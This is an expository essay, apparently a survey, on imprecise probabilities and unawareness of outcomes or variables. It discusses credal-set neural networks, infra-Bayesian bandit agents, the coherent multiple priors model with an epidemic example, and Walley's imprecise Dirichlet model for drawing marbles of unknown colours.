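Manchingal and Cuzzolin (2025), in *Epistemic Artificial Intelligence is Essential for Machine Learning Models*, make much broader claims for models of this type, which they call second-order models because the output is a credal set or a similar object instead of a single distribution. They argue that a model should first of all "learn from (or be ready for) the data it cannot see". They think second-order models would be "surprised" less often by unexpected data, and that a self-driving car using one would respond better to unforeseen situations.

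These claims are plausible for unforeseen inputs but too strong for unforeseen outcomes. Manchingal and Cuzzolin define the task as learning a map from inputs to an uncertainty measure, either on the possible answers or on the model's parameters. The designer fixes both spaces before training. Manchingal and Cuzzolin write that before any data arrive "anything is actually possible", but in such a model "anything" can only mean any answer on the fixed list.

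Their illustration with photographs has the same limit. A standard network mislabelled two difficult pictures, one of a pelican and one of a pug, with confidences of 86.9% and 94.95%. Their own network also got both wrong, but with confidences of 32.93% and 3.96%. Lower confidence in a wrong answer is useful, especially when a person can step in. But the networks' training labels included both pelicans and pugs, so the pictures only test doubt about listed outcomes.

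In *Epistemic Deep Learning*, Manchingal (2025) develops networks that assign belief directly to sets of classes such as {cat, dog}. A network can then represent uncertainty between cat and dog without dividing its belief between them. Ten classes give 1,013 sets of two or more, so she keeps only a small selection. All the sets still consist of known classes.

The best argument for these models is practical. Manchingal and Cuzzolin suggest that a car's planning software could act more cautiously when predictions are uncertain, and slowing down is a good response to most things a car can't identify. This approach works when the cautious action is safe whatever the object is. But a car with no label for trains might stop on a level crossing, where stopping is the worst thing to do, and its software couldn't detect the danger from the losses for its listed labels.

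### Learning from partial hypotheses

A Bayesian learner starts with a class of hypotheses, each a complete description of the environment, and its strongest performance guarantees assume that one of them is true. This assumption is implausible when the environment contains other agents as complex as the learner. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) describes two players, Alice and Bob, who each assume that the other's strategy belongs to some class H. A strategy that does well against everything in H may itself lie outside H, and if either player uses such a strategy, the other's assumption is false.

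Infra-Bayesianism, a theory that Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel have developed since 2020, allows hypotheses to be incomplete. Given a policy, a hypothesis specifies a set of probability distributions over histories, which are sequences of actions and observations. For the vessel, one hypothesis might be that pressure is high with probability at most 0.3 on any day when the pump is on, whatever happened before. It leaves open other details, such as whether high-pressure days come in clusters or follow some pattern too complicated to write down. The hypothesis class therefore need not include the true environment, as long as it includes a hypothesis that makes only true claims about it. The learner then chooses the policy with the best worst-case expected value.

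Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, showed that learning is possible on these terms in a simple setting. A bandit problem is a repeated choice among options, called arms after the levers of slot machines. Here each arm has a fixed credal set over outcomes, which the learner does not know. In each round the learner picks an arm, an adversary picks any distribution from that arm's set, and the learner sees an outcome drawn from it. Her regret after T rounds is

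T × V* − (her expected total reward),

where V* is the best worst-case expected reward that any arm offers to someone who knows the true credal sets but not the adversary's choices.

Kosoy and Pathak give an algorithm for a special case in which rewards and constraints are linear. It runs in polynomial time, and its regret over T rounds grows roughly as √T, so with 100 times as many rounds the average regret per round falls to about a tenth. No algorithm can improve on this rate except by logarithmic factors. The algorithm goes beyond robust optimisation with a ball fixed in advance, because the learner finds out enough about the correct credal sets to do almost as well as if she had known them. But she starts out knowing the arms, the set of possible outcomes, the class of hypotheses, and the reward for each combination of arm and outcome.

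The theory helps with some missing variables. Suppose corrosion of the vessel's wall gradually makes high pressure more common. This changes only the distribution over histories of pressure readings, so a broad enough hypothesis can be true of the vessel without mentioning the wall. But the alphabet of actions and observations is fixed. If the vessel ruptures and the gauge gives a reading that is not in the alphabet, no history contains that reading, so no hypothesis gives it a probability.

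The loss must also be a function of the history. Two plants could have identical pressure readings for a year, even though one has a sound vessel and the other has a corroded vessel that leaks solvent into the groundwater. Their histories are the same, so any function of the history gives them the same loss, however wide the set of distributions over histories is.

The engineer could also record each day's losses as an observation. The history would then include the costs of corrosion, even if nobody had thought of corrosion, and a hypothesis that bounded those costs could be true. This works well for costs that appear promptly in the accounts and fall within the range she has listed. It does not cover damage that no instrument measures. Such damage would also be a problem for guaranteed safe AI, the programme of proving AI systems safe relative to a world model.

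### The 2026 experiments

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents the first working agent of this kind for simple repeated choices. The agent stores a finite set of evaluators. Each has a probability distribution μ over histories, a scale λ and an offset b, and assigns a return function f the value λ × E[f] + b, where the expectation is taken under μ. The agent judges a policy by its lowest value under any evaluator. After an observation, it drops the histories that the observation rules out but adds their expected return to b, which keeps its later choices consistent with its original plan.

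With a single evaluator, the infra-Bayesian agent should behave like an ordinary Bayesian one, and its results matched a Bayesian agent's exactly in four two-armed bandits. Aryal and colleagues then gave it two arms whose chances of paying out could change every round, within 0.3 to 0.7 for arm 1 and 0.4 to 0.8 for arm 2. The agent always chose arm 2, which guaranteed an average payout of at least 0.4. It would keep choosing arm 2 even if arm 1 kept paying more, since an adversary might lower arm 1's chances once the agent switched. A Bayesian agent's choice depended on its prior, though a uniform prior would also have led it to arm 2.

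They also tested Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts 10 dollars in an opaque box only if it predicts that the agent will not take a second box, which contains 1 dollar. The agent followed the optimal policy of taking only the opaque box when the predictor's accuracy was above 0.55. It knew all the payoffs and the accuracy in advance, so it had nothing to learn.

The most informative experiment used two arms that gave a reward of 1 with probabilities 0.3 and 0.7. The agent did not know which was which. In risky worlds, the 0.7 arm was also a trap that sometimes gave −1,000, while safe worlds had no trap. The Bayesian agents assigned a prior probability to the world being risky, but the infra-Bayesian agent considered both types of world without assigning them probabilities. The table gives results for the infra-Bayesian agent and for a Bayesian agent that always took the action with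 the highest expected reward.

| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior 99% risky | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior 1% risky | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior 1% risky | 1.5% | 0.4 |

Aryal and colleagues report that the infra-Bayesian agent did as well as a Bayesian agent with the right prior and far better than one with a badly wrong prior. A Bayesian agent with the wrong prior did little better when it explored by Thompson sampling, with a median regret of 595.2. Thompson sampling acts on a hypothesis drawn at random according to its current probability. They also report that in mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent's caution made its median regret about 100 times the Bayesian's.

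These results concern wrong probabilities on a complete list of possibilities. Every agent, including the Bayesian that gave the risky world a probability of only 1%, had that world among its hypotheses and the reward of −1,000 among its possible outcomes. To test a missing outcome, the experimenters would have to delete the risky world from the agents' hypotheses but leave it in the environment. The infra-Bayesian agent would then consider only the safe type of world. Because it uses an ordinary Bayesian prior within each type, it would choose exactly as a Bayesian agent does and learn to prefer the trapped arm. Neither agent could update on the first −1,000 reward, because all their hypotheses would give it a probability of 0.

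## Can imprecise probabilities stand in for variables nobody has named?

In the heatwave example, a wider range for the probability of high pressure would have protected the engineer even if she had never thought about the weather. In *Ambiguity and Awareness*, Grant, Guerdjikova and Quiggin (2020) build a general theory on this possibility, which they call the coherent multiple priors model. A prior is a probability distribution that someone holds before new evidence arrives. They argue that people hold several priors because they are unaware of some relevant variables, and that each prior is the right one for some state of those variables. If so, a credal set can already allow for missing variables.

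### An epidemic with a hidden variable

In the main example, a policy-maker has to respond to a new disease. She can run a cheap hygiene campaign or quarantine the whole population. She knows that the campaign is more likely to succeed if people comply voluntarily. It is also more likely to succeed if households are small, but this has never occurred to her. Her outcome space therefore has four outcomes: the campaign succeeds or fails, with high or low compliance.

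Someone who had thought of household size would use these distributions:

| Households | Success, high compliance | Failure, high compliance | Success, low compliance | Failure, low compliance | Success overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 3/11 | 0 | 4/11 | 4/11 | 7/11 |
| Large | 9/26 | 9/26 | 0 | 8/26 | 9/26 |
| Average, with weights 11/24 and 13/24 | 15/48 | 9/48 | 8/48 | 16/48 | 23/48 |

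Grant and colleagues suppose that traditional societies with large families are more willing to follow official advice, so compliance is more common with large households. But at either level of compliance, the campaign works better with small households.

The policy-maker cannot draw up this table, but she can read about trials in other countries. Suppose one trial took place in a country with small households and another in a country with large ones. The success rates differ by more than chance can explain, so she concludes that the countries differ in some way that matters. She could average the results, but Grant and colleagues object that the average would be wrong for her own country, which is of some particular type. She could also weight each trial by how closely its country resembles hers. Since she doesn't know which resemblances matter, the weights would be guesses, and she could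 not defend them to a colleague who guessed differently.

Grant and colleagues suggest that she instead keep both distributions and all their mixtures, since most real countries have households of both sizes. Her probability of success then ranges from 9/26 (about 0.35) to 7/11 (about 0.64).

A fully aware policy-maker who gives small households a probability of 11/24 would put the probability of success at 23/48, or about 0.48. This lies inside the range, and it would do so for any probability of small households, because

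P(success) = P(small) × P(success given small) + P(large) × P(success given large).

The right-hand side is a weighted average of 7/11 and 9/26, so it cannot lie outside the range between them. The same argument works for any event in the outcome space and any number of hidden values. The policy-maker therefore gets a correct bound without knowing what the hidden variable is, which is the main reason to take the theory seriously.

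A policy-maker who is unaware of a variable may still choose the option with the lower expected payoff. Grant and colleagues assign a payoff of 1 to a successful campaign, 1/2 to a successful quarantine and 0 to an uncontrolled epidemic. Quarantine works with probability 4/5, so its expected payoff is 2/5. The fully aware policy-maker prefers the campaign, whose expected payoff is 23/48. If the unaware policy-maker judges each option by its lowest expected payoff, she values the campaign at 9/26 and chooses quarantine. Grant and colleagues describe this as an instance of the precautionary principle, though their theory does not require this decision rule.

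She can sometimes reach a clear answer by learning about compliance. If compliance is high, the campaign succeeds with probability between 1/2 and 1, so it is a better option than quarantine whatever the household size. If compliance is low, the probability is between 0 and 1/2, and which option is better still depends on household size, the variable she has not thought of.

### The representation result

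In the general model, a finite list of true-or-false propositions describes the world, and a person has thought of only some of them. A hidden state h specifies which of the others are true. Let π be the distribution she would hold if she were aware of everything. Her credal set then consists of

all weighted averages of the distributions π(· given h), with one such distribution for each hidden state h.

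With n hidden propositions, there are up to 2ⁿ of these conditional distributions. If there are no hidden propositions, the set contains just π, so unawareness is the only source of imprecision in this model.

Grant and colleagues derive this from axioms about preferences. Five of them, largely from earlier work by Ghirardato, Maccheroni and Marinacci, ensure that a person at each level of awareness has a unique closed, convex credal set. One option is unambiguously at least as good as another if its expected payoff is at least as high under every member of that set. A sixth axiom, Unanimity, connects the levels by requiring that a partly aware person rank one option unambiguously above another exactly when her fully aware self would rank them that way in every hidden state. This fixes her credal set, because two different closed, convex sets would give different rankings for some pair of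 options.

Part of Unanimity is easy to accept. If the campaign is better with small households and also with large ones, then someone who has never thought about household size should prefer it. The axiom also requires the converse. Whenever some hidden fact would reverse a ranking, she must be unsure of that ranking, even though she doesn't know why. Grant and colleagues reply that "representative and accurate empirical evidence" would reflect such a reversal even if she did not know its cause. The theorem therefore describes the beliefs of someone with very good evidence, and getting that evidence is most of the difficulty.

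Unawareness probably does not explain all imprecision either. An earlier draft of *Ambiguity and awareness* (Grant, Guerdjikova and Quiggin, 2019) applies the idea to a version of Ellsberg's urn in which a ball's colour depends partly on a number the bettor has never heard of. But in the original urn, the bettor knows that the only thing she hasn't been told is how many of the balls are black, and many people still avoid betting on black.

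### Why the set shrinks

Suppose an adviser mentions household size, so that each of the policy-maker's four outcomes splits in two. Grant and colleagues assume that the policy-maker then gives small households the correct probability of 11/24. The weighted average replaces her two earlier distributions, and her range for the probability of success shrinks to the single value 23/48.

If three propositions had been hidden, she would have started with up to eight conditional distributions on four outcomes. As she became aware of the propositions one at a time, she would have had four distributions on eight outcomes, then two on sixteen, and finally one on thirty-two. At each step, Grant and colleagues write, the state space doubles "while the set of priors halves". The order in which she becomes aware of the propositions does not affect the final distribution, as long as no other information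 arrives in the meantime. When information does arrive, she updates each distribution in the usual way.

The engineer had the opposite experience with corrosion, which widened her range of expected losses from 1–3 to 1–37. One reason is that corrosion changed the losses, while household size changes only the probabilities. The other is that the engineer had no evidence about corrosion, but the policy-maker gets an exact probability for small households as soon as she thinks of them. Without that probability, her range for success would still be 9/26 to 7/11. (In some rival models that Grant and colleagues mention, imprecision can increase with awareness.)

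Knowing what to measure still helps considerably, and a rough measurement may be enough. The campaign has the higher expected payoff whenever the probability of small households is above about 0.19, so a survey that put that probability anywhere between 0.3 and 0.6 would settle the choice.

In this example, the policy-maker might not need the adviser. Grant and colleagues say that she knows her population well enough to give high compliance a definite probability, 1/2 in their numbers. The distribution for small households gives high compliance a probability of 3/11, and the one for large households gives it 9/13. The only mixture of the two that gives 1/2 puts weight 11/24 on small households. A policy-maker who trusted her credal set could therefore work out the correct 23/48 without learning what distinguishes the countries. This works only because she has just two distributions to mix.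 With three, many mixtures could match the compliance figure.

### Latent variables in statistics

Statisticians have long worked with latent variables, which affect the data but do not appear in them. Grant and colleagues use these to make their theory less exotic. Suppose an outcome depends on some measured variables and on one yes-or-no variable u. An analyst who can observe u includes it in her model. If she knows about u but cannot observe it, she can fit a mixture model, which gives u a probability in each case. The usual method, expectation-maximization, alternates between estimating how probable each value of u is in each case and using those probabilities to re-estimate the model's other parameters.

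Grant and colleagues compare an analyst who is unaware of u with someone who has two models, one for each value of u, and whose expected payoff could lie anywhere between the two models' predictions. They also conjecture that a person who alternates between new ideas and new information might be following a real-time version of expectation-maximization.

The comparison shows that analysts can estimate a variable's effects from data without naming the variable. A mixture model can separate patients into two groups before anyone knows what makes the groups different. But the analyst has to choose to include a latent variable and specify how many values it can take. Someone who has not thought of u would have no reason to fit two models, and could not fit them separately unless the data were already grouped by u.

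In the epidemic example the data come in such groups, because each trial country has households of one size. If the policy-maker had instead received the results as a single data set, with small households in 11/24 of the cases, she would have seen one success rate, 23/48, and no disagreement to represent with a credal set. Household size would have mattered just as much. If her own country had only large households, the correct figure would have been 9/26, and her precise estimate would have been too high.

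### A country outside the interval

Some researchers in machine learning build credal sets from grouped data in much the same way. *Credal Learning Theory* (Caprio, Sultana and colleagues, 2024) proposes inferring a credal set from several training sets, because the data a program meets in use often follow a different distribution from its training data. *Structured Credal Learning* (Venkatesh, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2026) combines a list of environments, such as hospitals with different patients, with a list of labellers, such as doctors who read the same scans differently. Each pair of environment and labeller gives a distribution, and the credal set contains all mixtures of these distributions, because nobody knows how often each pair will occur in use.

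Like the policy-maker's range, this set allows for causes that nobody has identified, so it can include hospitals that differ for unknown reasons. Venkatesh and colleagues give a bound on a trained program's error that holds with high probability for any target distribution in the set. The bound does not apply to a new hospital whose distribution lies outside the set.

The policy-maker could face such a case. Suppose both trial countries had reliable running water but hers does not, and she has not thought of this either. In her country, the campaign succeeds a fifth of the time when compliance is high and never when it is low. If high compliance has probability 1/2, her four outcomes have probabilities 1/10, 4/10, 0 and 5/10. The campaign's probability of success is therefore 0.1, but every mixture of the two trials puts it at 0.35 or higher.

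This can reverse a choice that looks safe. If quarantine worked with probability 3/5 instead of 4/5, its expected payoff would be 0.3. The campaign would look better under every distribution in her credal set, with an expected payoff of at least 0.35, but its true expected payoff in her country would be 0.1.

The theorem still holds, because running water is one of the hidden propositions and so the coherent credal set includes distributions for countries without it. The set she inferred from the trials is a different one, and she cannot tell this by examining it. Grant and colleagues point out that coherence can be tested in principle. Once a person is fully aware, an observer can elicit her distribution on the full space and calculate which credal set she should have held at any earlier stage, but by then she no longer needs the credal set.

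More trials would help. Suppose the policy-maker's country and n trial countries are a random sample from the same population of countries, each trial measures its country's success rate exactly, and no two rates are equal. Each of the n + 1 countries is then equally likely to have the lowest rate, and equally likely to have the highest. So the probability that her country's rate falls outside the trials' range is 2/(n + 1), which is 2/3 for two trials and 1/10 for nineteen. This holds whatever the hidden variables are, but it depends on random sampling, so it would not cover a new strain of the virus that made hand-washing useless everywhere.

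A hidden difference may also have had little effect in the groups sampled. Venkatesh and colleagues simulated two labellers who disagreed only about inputs in a certain range. When few inputs fell in that range, the labellers appeared to agree. As the inputs moved towards it, the distance between the resulting distributions rose sharply, even though the two environments remained equally far apart. Similarly, trials in countries where almost everyone complies would provide little evidence about how the campaign performs when people don't.

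### Where hidden variables end and chance begins

The policy-maker could try to protect herself by allowing for every hidden state, not just the ones that occurred in the trials. Her credal set would then depend on how much detail a hidden state contains. Grant and colleagues keep their credal set fairly narrow by assuming that only compliance and household size matter. In their example, the campaign succeeds half the time when households are small and compliance is low, and they treat the remaining variation as chance.

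But some of what looks like chance depends on further facts, such as whether an infected traveller went to a large wedding. If the hidden state includes enough of these facts, it almost determines whether the campaign succeeds. The conditional probability of success is then close to 0 in some hidden states and close to 1 in others. The credal set includes a distribution for every hidden state, however improbable the state is, so it gives a range of nearly 0 to 1. Savage's grand world has the same problem.

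She could avoid it by leaving out hidden states that are too improbable to matter, but that would require probabilities for things she has not thought of. The range in the example is useful because Grant and colleagues, who can see the full space, decided what to count as a hidden variable and what to leave to chance. The policy-maker cannot make that decision herself. A range based on trials may be too narrow, and one that covers every hidden state may be too wide to help her choose.

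### Effects that the outcome space cannot express

The model also restricts the options a person can consider to those whose payoffs depend only on outcomes she can describe, as Grant and colleagues state explicitly. A hidden variable may therefore change the probability of a successful quarantine but not how good a successful quarantine is.

Suppose that isolation harms people in small households so much that a successful quarantine has a payoff of 0.2 where households are small and 0.5 where they are large. Its expected payoff is then 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 with small households and 0.4 with large ones, or 0.29 on average. The unaware policy-maker calculates 0.4 under every distribution in her credal set. She chose quarantine because its result seemed not to depend on anything she was unaware of, but its payoff also depends on household size, and nothing in her credal set indicates this.

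*Financial Market Equilibrium with Bounded Awareness* (Guerdjikova and Quiggin, 2020) applies a similar restriction to investors. In its example, a bond pays the same in a boom and a slump, while a share pays more than the bond in a boom and nothing in a slump. An investor who does not distinguish booms from slumps cannot describe what the share pays, so the paper assumes she buys only the bond. She misses some profits, but the restriction protects her from false beliefs about her investments. No such restriction protected the engineer, whose loss table left out the wall.

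Epstein, Marinacci and Seo (2007), in *Coarse contingencies and ambiguity*, drop this restriction. They describe a person who knows that her contingencies leave out details that could affect results. An investor whose entire theory is that "something will happen" cannot rule out any distribution of returns. If she is indifferent between two investments, she may strictly prefer a mixture of them, because an unforeseen detail that ruins one may leave the other unharmed. This is closer to the engineer's situation with corrosion. But the model still gives her a list of the preferences she might turn out to have, all over a fixed set of alternatives. That list has to include the preferences that corrosion would give her, even if she does not foresee corrosion itself.

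Guerdjikova, Piermont and Quiggin (2025), in *Do You Know What I Mean?*, consider two people who describe the price of oil differently. One uses steps of 10 dollars and the other uses steps of 100 yuan, with 100 yuan worth 15 dollars. "Between 500 and 700 yuan" therefore means between 75 and 105 dollars, which the first person cannot express exactly. The largest range she can express within it is 80 to 100 dollars, and the smallest that contains it is 70 to 110 dollars. Her probability for the narrower range is a lower probability for the statement in yuan, and her probability for the wider one is an upper probability. An interval is the right response here because her description is too coarse.

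But the price of oil briefly fell below zero early in the Covid pandemic. Suppose the second person allows for negative prices and the first has never considered them. The statement "below 200 yuan" then includes prices that the first person cannot describe. She can approximate it from the inside with the range 0 to 30 dollars, but none of her statements covers all of it, so she has no upper probability for it. Guerdjikova and colleagues add that someone who implicitly rules out a real possibility must have some incorrect probabilities, but someone who only fails to draw a distinction may not.

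Imprecision can therefore stand in for an unnamed variable only if the variable acts by changing the probabilities of outcomes already listed and the evidence covers enough of its values. Even then, the policy-maker could not infer from the range of 9/26 to 7/11 that a variable was missing, because a lack of data could have produced the same range.

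## Can inferences be made independent of the chosen list of outcomes?

The policy-maker inferred her credal set from trials, but she first needed a list of outcomes, and sometimes there is no obvious list. In *Inferences from Multinomial Data*, Walley (1996) gives the example of someone who is about to draw a marble from a closed bag and wants to know the probability that it is red. She has no idea which colours are in the bag, so she may be unable to write down an outcome space. Walley concluded that her inferences should not depend on which space she uses.

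Walley turned the idea that inferences should not depend on the chosen list of outcomes into two principles. The embedding principle requires an event to have the same lower and upper probabilities, before the first draw, in every outcome space that contains it. The representation invariance principle requires the same after some draws. If someone gives red a probability between 1/8 and 3/8 using the list {red, other}, they should give it the same range using {red, blue, green, other}. Walley also used a symmetry principle, which requires all listed colours to have the same lower probability and the same upper probability before the first draw.

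These principles suit work in which the list of outcomes changes as observations come in, such as recording the species in a forest. But in *Coherent Predictive Inference under Exchangeability with Imprecise Probabilities*, de Cooman, De Bock and Diniz (2015) are careful not to claim that the principles are always reasonable.

Many people seem to start where Walley does, with a lower probability of 0 and an upper probability of 1. In *Human Judgment under Sample Space Ignorance*, Smithson, Bartos and Takemura (1999) told participants only that a bag held marbles of unknown colours. Of 99 participants, 59 gave those two values for red. When participants were also asked about "blue or yellow", 61% gave it the same lower and upper probabilities as they had given red.

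### Why a single prior fails

Suppose she draws six marbles, and they are blue, green, blue, blue, green and red. A Bayesian statistician would start with a prior distribution over the proportions of colours in the bag, usually a Dirichlet distribution. This works as if she had already seen some imaginary marbles of each colour. If there are α_j imaginary marbles of colour j and s in total, and n_j of the n real draws had that colour, then

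P(next marble has colour j) = (n_j + α_j) / (n + s).

The uniform prior treats all mixtures of the listed colours as equally likely, which amounts to adding one imaginary marble per colour. With k colours on the list, the probability of red is (1 + 1)/(6 + k) = 2/(6 + k). This is 1/4 with the list {red, other} and 1/5 with {red, blue, green, other}. If she lists light red, dark red and other, two of the three imaginary marbles are red, and the probability of red is 3/9. Lee reworked Walley's example in software and got the same three values.

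With longer lists of outcomes, the same draws can give almost any probability. The probability of red is 94/100 if the list has 93 shades of red and one category for everything else, but 2/200 if it has one category for red and 193 for other colours.

The uniform prior adds an imaginary marble for every new category. *The Imprecise Dirichlet Model* (Bernard, 2006) shows that other standard priors limit this effect. Perks's prior divides a single imaginary marble equally among the categories, so the probability of red still depends on the list but always lies between 1/7 and 2/7. Haldane's prior adds no imaginary marbles, so the probability of red is 1/6 whatever the list. However, it gives probability 0 to every colour that has not appeared, so if the first draw is red, it makes red certain on the second.

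### The imprecise Dirichlet model

Walley's solution was to fix the total number of imaginary marbles, s, and use every possible way of dividing them among the colours. If colour j gets a share t_j of the total, its probability after n draws is

(n_j + s × t_j) / (n + s).

The shares are positive and sum to 1, so t_j can be as close to 0 or 1 as she likes. This gives the bounds

- lower probability = n_j / (n + s)
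- upper probability = (n_j + s) / (n + s).

With s = 2, the range for red is 1/8 to 3/8. The formula does not include the number of listed colours, so the range is the same for every list that separates red from something else. Before the first draw, the range is 0 to 1.

Merging two categories adds their real and imaginary marbles together and leaves s unchanged. "Red or green", which occurred three times, therefore has a range of 3/8 to 5/8, whether she merges the colours before or after applying the model. Its upper probability is less than the sum of those for red (3/8) and green (4/8), because the two imaginary marbles cannot both be red and both be green at once.

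The imprecise Dirichlet model and the vacuous credal set both start from a range of 0 to 1, but only the imprecise Dirichlet model can learn, because all its priors have the same limited strength. One prior may start with red almost impossible and another with red almost certain, but each counts for only as much as two marbles, so six real draws outweigh it. The vacuous set also contains priors that count for as much as a million marbles, which six draws would barely change.

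The person who uses the model is therefore not completely ignorant about the bag, but in a state statisticians call near-ignorance. For example, she cannot be almost sure that the bag is half red and half blue, since this would take a much stronger prior. In such a bag the product of the two proportions is 1/4, but the formula in *New Prior Near-ignorance Models on the Simplex* (Mangili and Benavoli, 2013) limits the expected product to 1/6 when s = 2.

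### How much the invariance settles

Walley showed that one model satisfies his principles. In *Representation insensitivity in immediate prediction under exchangeability*, de Cooman, Miranda and Quaeghebeur (2007) asked what any such model must look like. They studied systems that contain one model for every finite list of categories. A system is representation insensitive if merging, splitting, renaming or swapping categories never changes its predictions, apart from the labels. The lower expected value of a bet then depends only on which payoffs are possible and how often past draws would have produced each one.

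If a system's inferences don't depend on the chosen list of outcomes, its first prediction must be vacuous. Before the first draw from three colours, a, b and c, the events "a", "b" and "a or b" have each occurred zero times, so they must all have the same lower probability x. The lower probability of "a or b" is at least the sum of the lower probabilities of a and b, so x ≥ 2x, which is possible only if x = 0. No system made up entirely of single distributions can meet this condition.

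Insensitivity does not guarantee any learning, because a system that stays vacuous forever also qualifies. At the other extreme is a system that is vacuous before the first draw and then uses the observed frequencies, as Haldane's prior does. To get something more useful, de Cooman and colleagues write, one has to make a "leap of faith" and add an assumption. The imprecise Dirichlet model mixes the two extremes:

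lower expected payoff = n/(n + s) × (average payoff in past draws) + s/(n + s) × (lowest possible payoff).

For a bet that pays 1 on red and 0 otherwise, this is 6/8 × 1/6 + 2/8 × 0 = 1/8, as before.

Researchers conjectured that the imprecise Dirichlet model was the only one to combine representation insensitivity with another attractive property, specificity. Suppose a friend sees the next marble and reveals only that it is red or green. Under specificity, the person can ignore her three blue draws and apply the model to the one red and two green ones, which gives red a probability range of 1/5 to 3/5. In 2015 de Cooman and colleagues disproved the conjecture by showing that infinitely many systems have both properties. They needed a further technical condition to show that the model gives the most cautious predictions allowed.

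Walley's principles are also compatible with methods of other kinds. *A New Method for Multinomial Inference using Dempster-Shafer Theory* (2024) presents one that assigns belief to sets of outcomes. Mangili and Benavoli constructed a set of priors, most of which are not Dirichlet distributions, with a range from (n_j − s)/n to (n_j + s)/n, cut off at 0 and 1. After one red marble in six draws, list-independent methods give the following ranges:

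| Method | Probability of red next |
|---|---|
| Always vacuous | 0 to 1 |
| Observed frequency | 1/6 |
| Imprecise Dirichlet, s = 1 | 1/7 to 2/7 |
| Imprecise Dirichlet, s = 2 | 1/8 to 3/8 |
| Mangili and Benavoli, s = 1 | 0 to 1/3 |
| Mangili and Benavoli, s = 2 | 0 to 1/2 |

Someone who accepts representation invariance therefore still has to choose a method and usually a value of s. In the imprecise Dirichlet model, s is the number of draws needed to reduce the width of the range from 1 to 1/2. Walley suggested 1 or 2, and he insisted on choosing s without regard to the list, because otherwise the list would affect the results. A small s makes the model learn fast. After a single red draw, the lower probability of another red is 1/2 with s = 1 and 1/3 with s = 2, and some of Walley's critics found these values too high. A large s gives ranges too wide to be useful. No fixed s covers the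 uniform prior for every list, since that prior has one imaginary marble per category. In 2006, Bernard described the choice of s as unsettled.

### Should the amount of detail matter?

Coolen and Augustin (2005), in *Learning from multinomial data*, reject representation invariance. They argue that a more detailed record should lead to wider probability ranges because it spreads the same number of observations over more categories. In one of Walley's examples, the first three marbles drawn are yellow, blue and white. With s = 2, the imprecise Dirichlet model gives a probability between 1/5 and 3/5 that the next marble will be red or yellow, however the draws are recorded. In Coolen and Augustin's model, the range is 0 to 2/3 if the draws are recorded as "one red or yellow, two other", and 0 to 1 if yellow, blue and white are listed separately.

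Their model treats each draw as a spin of a wheel on which each category occupies a single unbroken segment. Three past results divide the wheel into three equal slices, and the next spin is equally likely to land in any of them. If blue and white are separate categories, the slice between the blue and white results could be red and the other two could be yellow. If both count as "other", that slice must be "other" too, so the probability of red or yellow is at most 2/3.

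A person with the detailed record could therefore narrow her range by discarding detail. This seems odd, but Coolen and Augustin accept it in return for more detailed inferences. Their ranges are coherent for any given way of recording the data, and coherence alone does not require representation invariance.

### Marbles recorded in the wrong colour

The imprecise Dirichlet model assumes that she records every colour correctly. In *Limits of Learning from Imperfect Observations under Prior Ignorance*, Piatti, Zaffalon and Trojani (2005) found that if she can mistake any colour for any other, the probability range for every colour stays at 0 to 1, however many marbles she draws and however rare the mistakes are.

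Suppose there are two colours, s = 2, and she records two red marbles. With perfect observation, the probability that the next marble is red ranges from 1/2 to 1. Now suppose she records the wrong colour 1% of the time. A prior that gives red a share t of 0.001 leads to a probability of about 0.38. With a share of 0.00001, the probability is about 0.016, and it approaches 0 as the share does. Someone with such an extreme prior would attribute both records to error, because she is so sure that the bag has almost no red marbles. More records do not help, because the set always contains a prior extreme enough to make error the more likely explanation for them.

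A prior has to be very extreme to push a colour's probability close to 1. In another example, with 35 records and an error rate of 20%, a prior that gives one colour a share of 0.99999 still leaves its probability at only about a third, although the probability reaches 1 in the limit as that share approaches 1. Some kinds of error are also less harmful. If only red marbles can be recorded as red, a single record of red is enough to give red a positive lower probability.

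Piatti and colleagues show that applying the model to the recorded colours and correcting for errors afterwards can produce an upper probability below 0. This can happen, for example, when a colour is absent from ten records and the error rate is 20%.

Piatti, Zaffalon and colleagues later extended the result, in *Limits of Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance* (2009), to other sets of near-ignorant priors and to variables seen only indirectly, such as a patient's health seen through a diagnostic test. They suggest that statisticians may have to give up the symmetry and embedding principles in practice. A simple repair shows why. Requiring every listed colour to have a share of at least 0.01 rules out the extreme priors, so she can learn. But splitting red into two shades then raises red's minimum share to 0.02, so her probabilities depend on the list again.

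### Which changes to the list are covered?

Representation invariance applies to bets that pay the same on all the categories being merged. Suppose the engineer recorded high pressure in the vessel on 20 of 100 days. With s = 2, the probability of high pressure tomorrow is between 20/102 and 22/102, and these bounds stay the same if she adds the condition of the wall to her list. Her expected loss can still change, because the losses depend on the wall. She also cannot count the finer categories, because her records do not show on which days the wall was corroded.

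The model also assumes that she observes one variable repeatedly and that the order of the observations doesn't matter. If all 20 high-pressure days came at the end of the period, something about the vessel has probably changed, but the range is still 20/102 to 22/102.

Finally, Bernard requires the categories to be exhaustive and notes that one can add "other colours" to make them so. For the bag, the range for red is 1/8 to 3/8 on both {red, blue, green} and {red, blue, green, other}, because both lists reduce to {red, not red}. But the event "red, blue or green" has probability 1 on the shorter list and a range of 6/8 to 1 on the longer one, because the model allows an unseen colour a probability of up to s/(n + s). Invariance under regrouping does not determine which of the two lists to use.

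If the engineer lists only normal and high pressure as outcomes, her 100 days of records give an upper expected loss of (20 × 10 + 2 × 10)/102, or about 2.2. If she adds rupture, with a loss of 1,000, the two imaginary days can both be ruptures, and the upper expected loss rises to (20 × 10 + 2 × 1,000)/102, or about 21.6.

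## How probable is an outcome that has never been seen?

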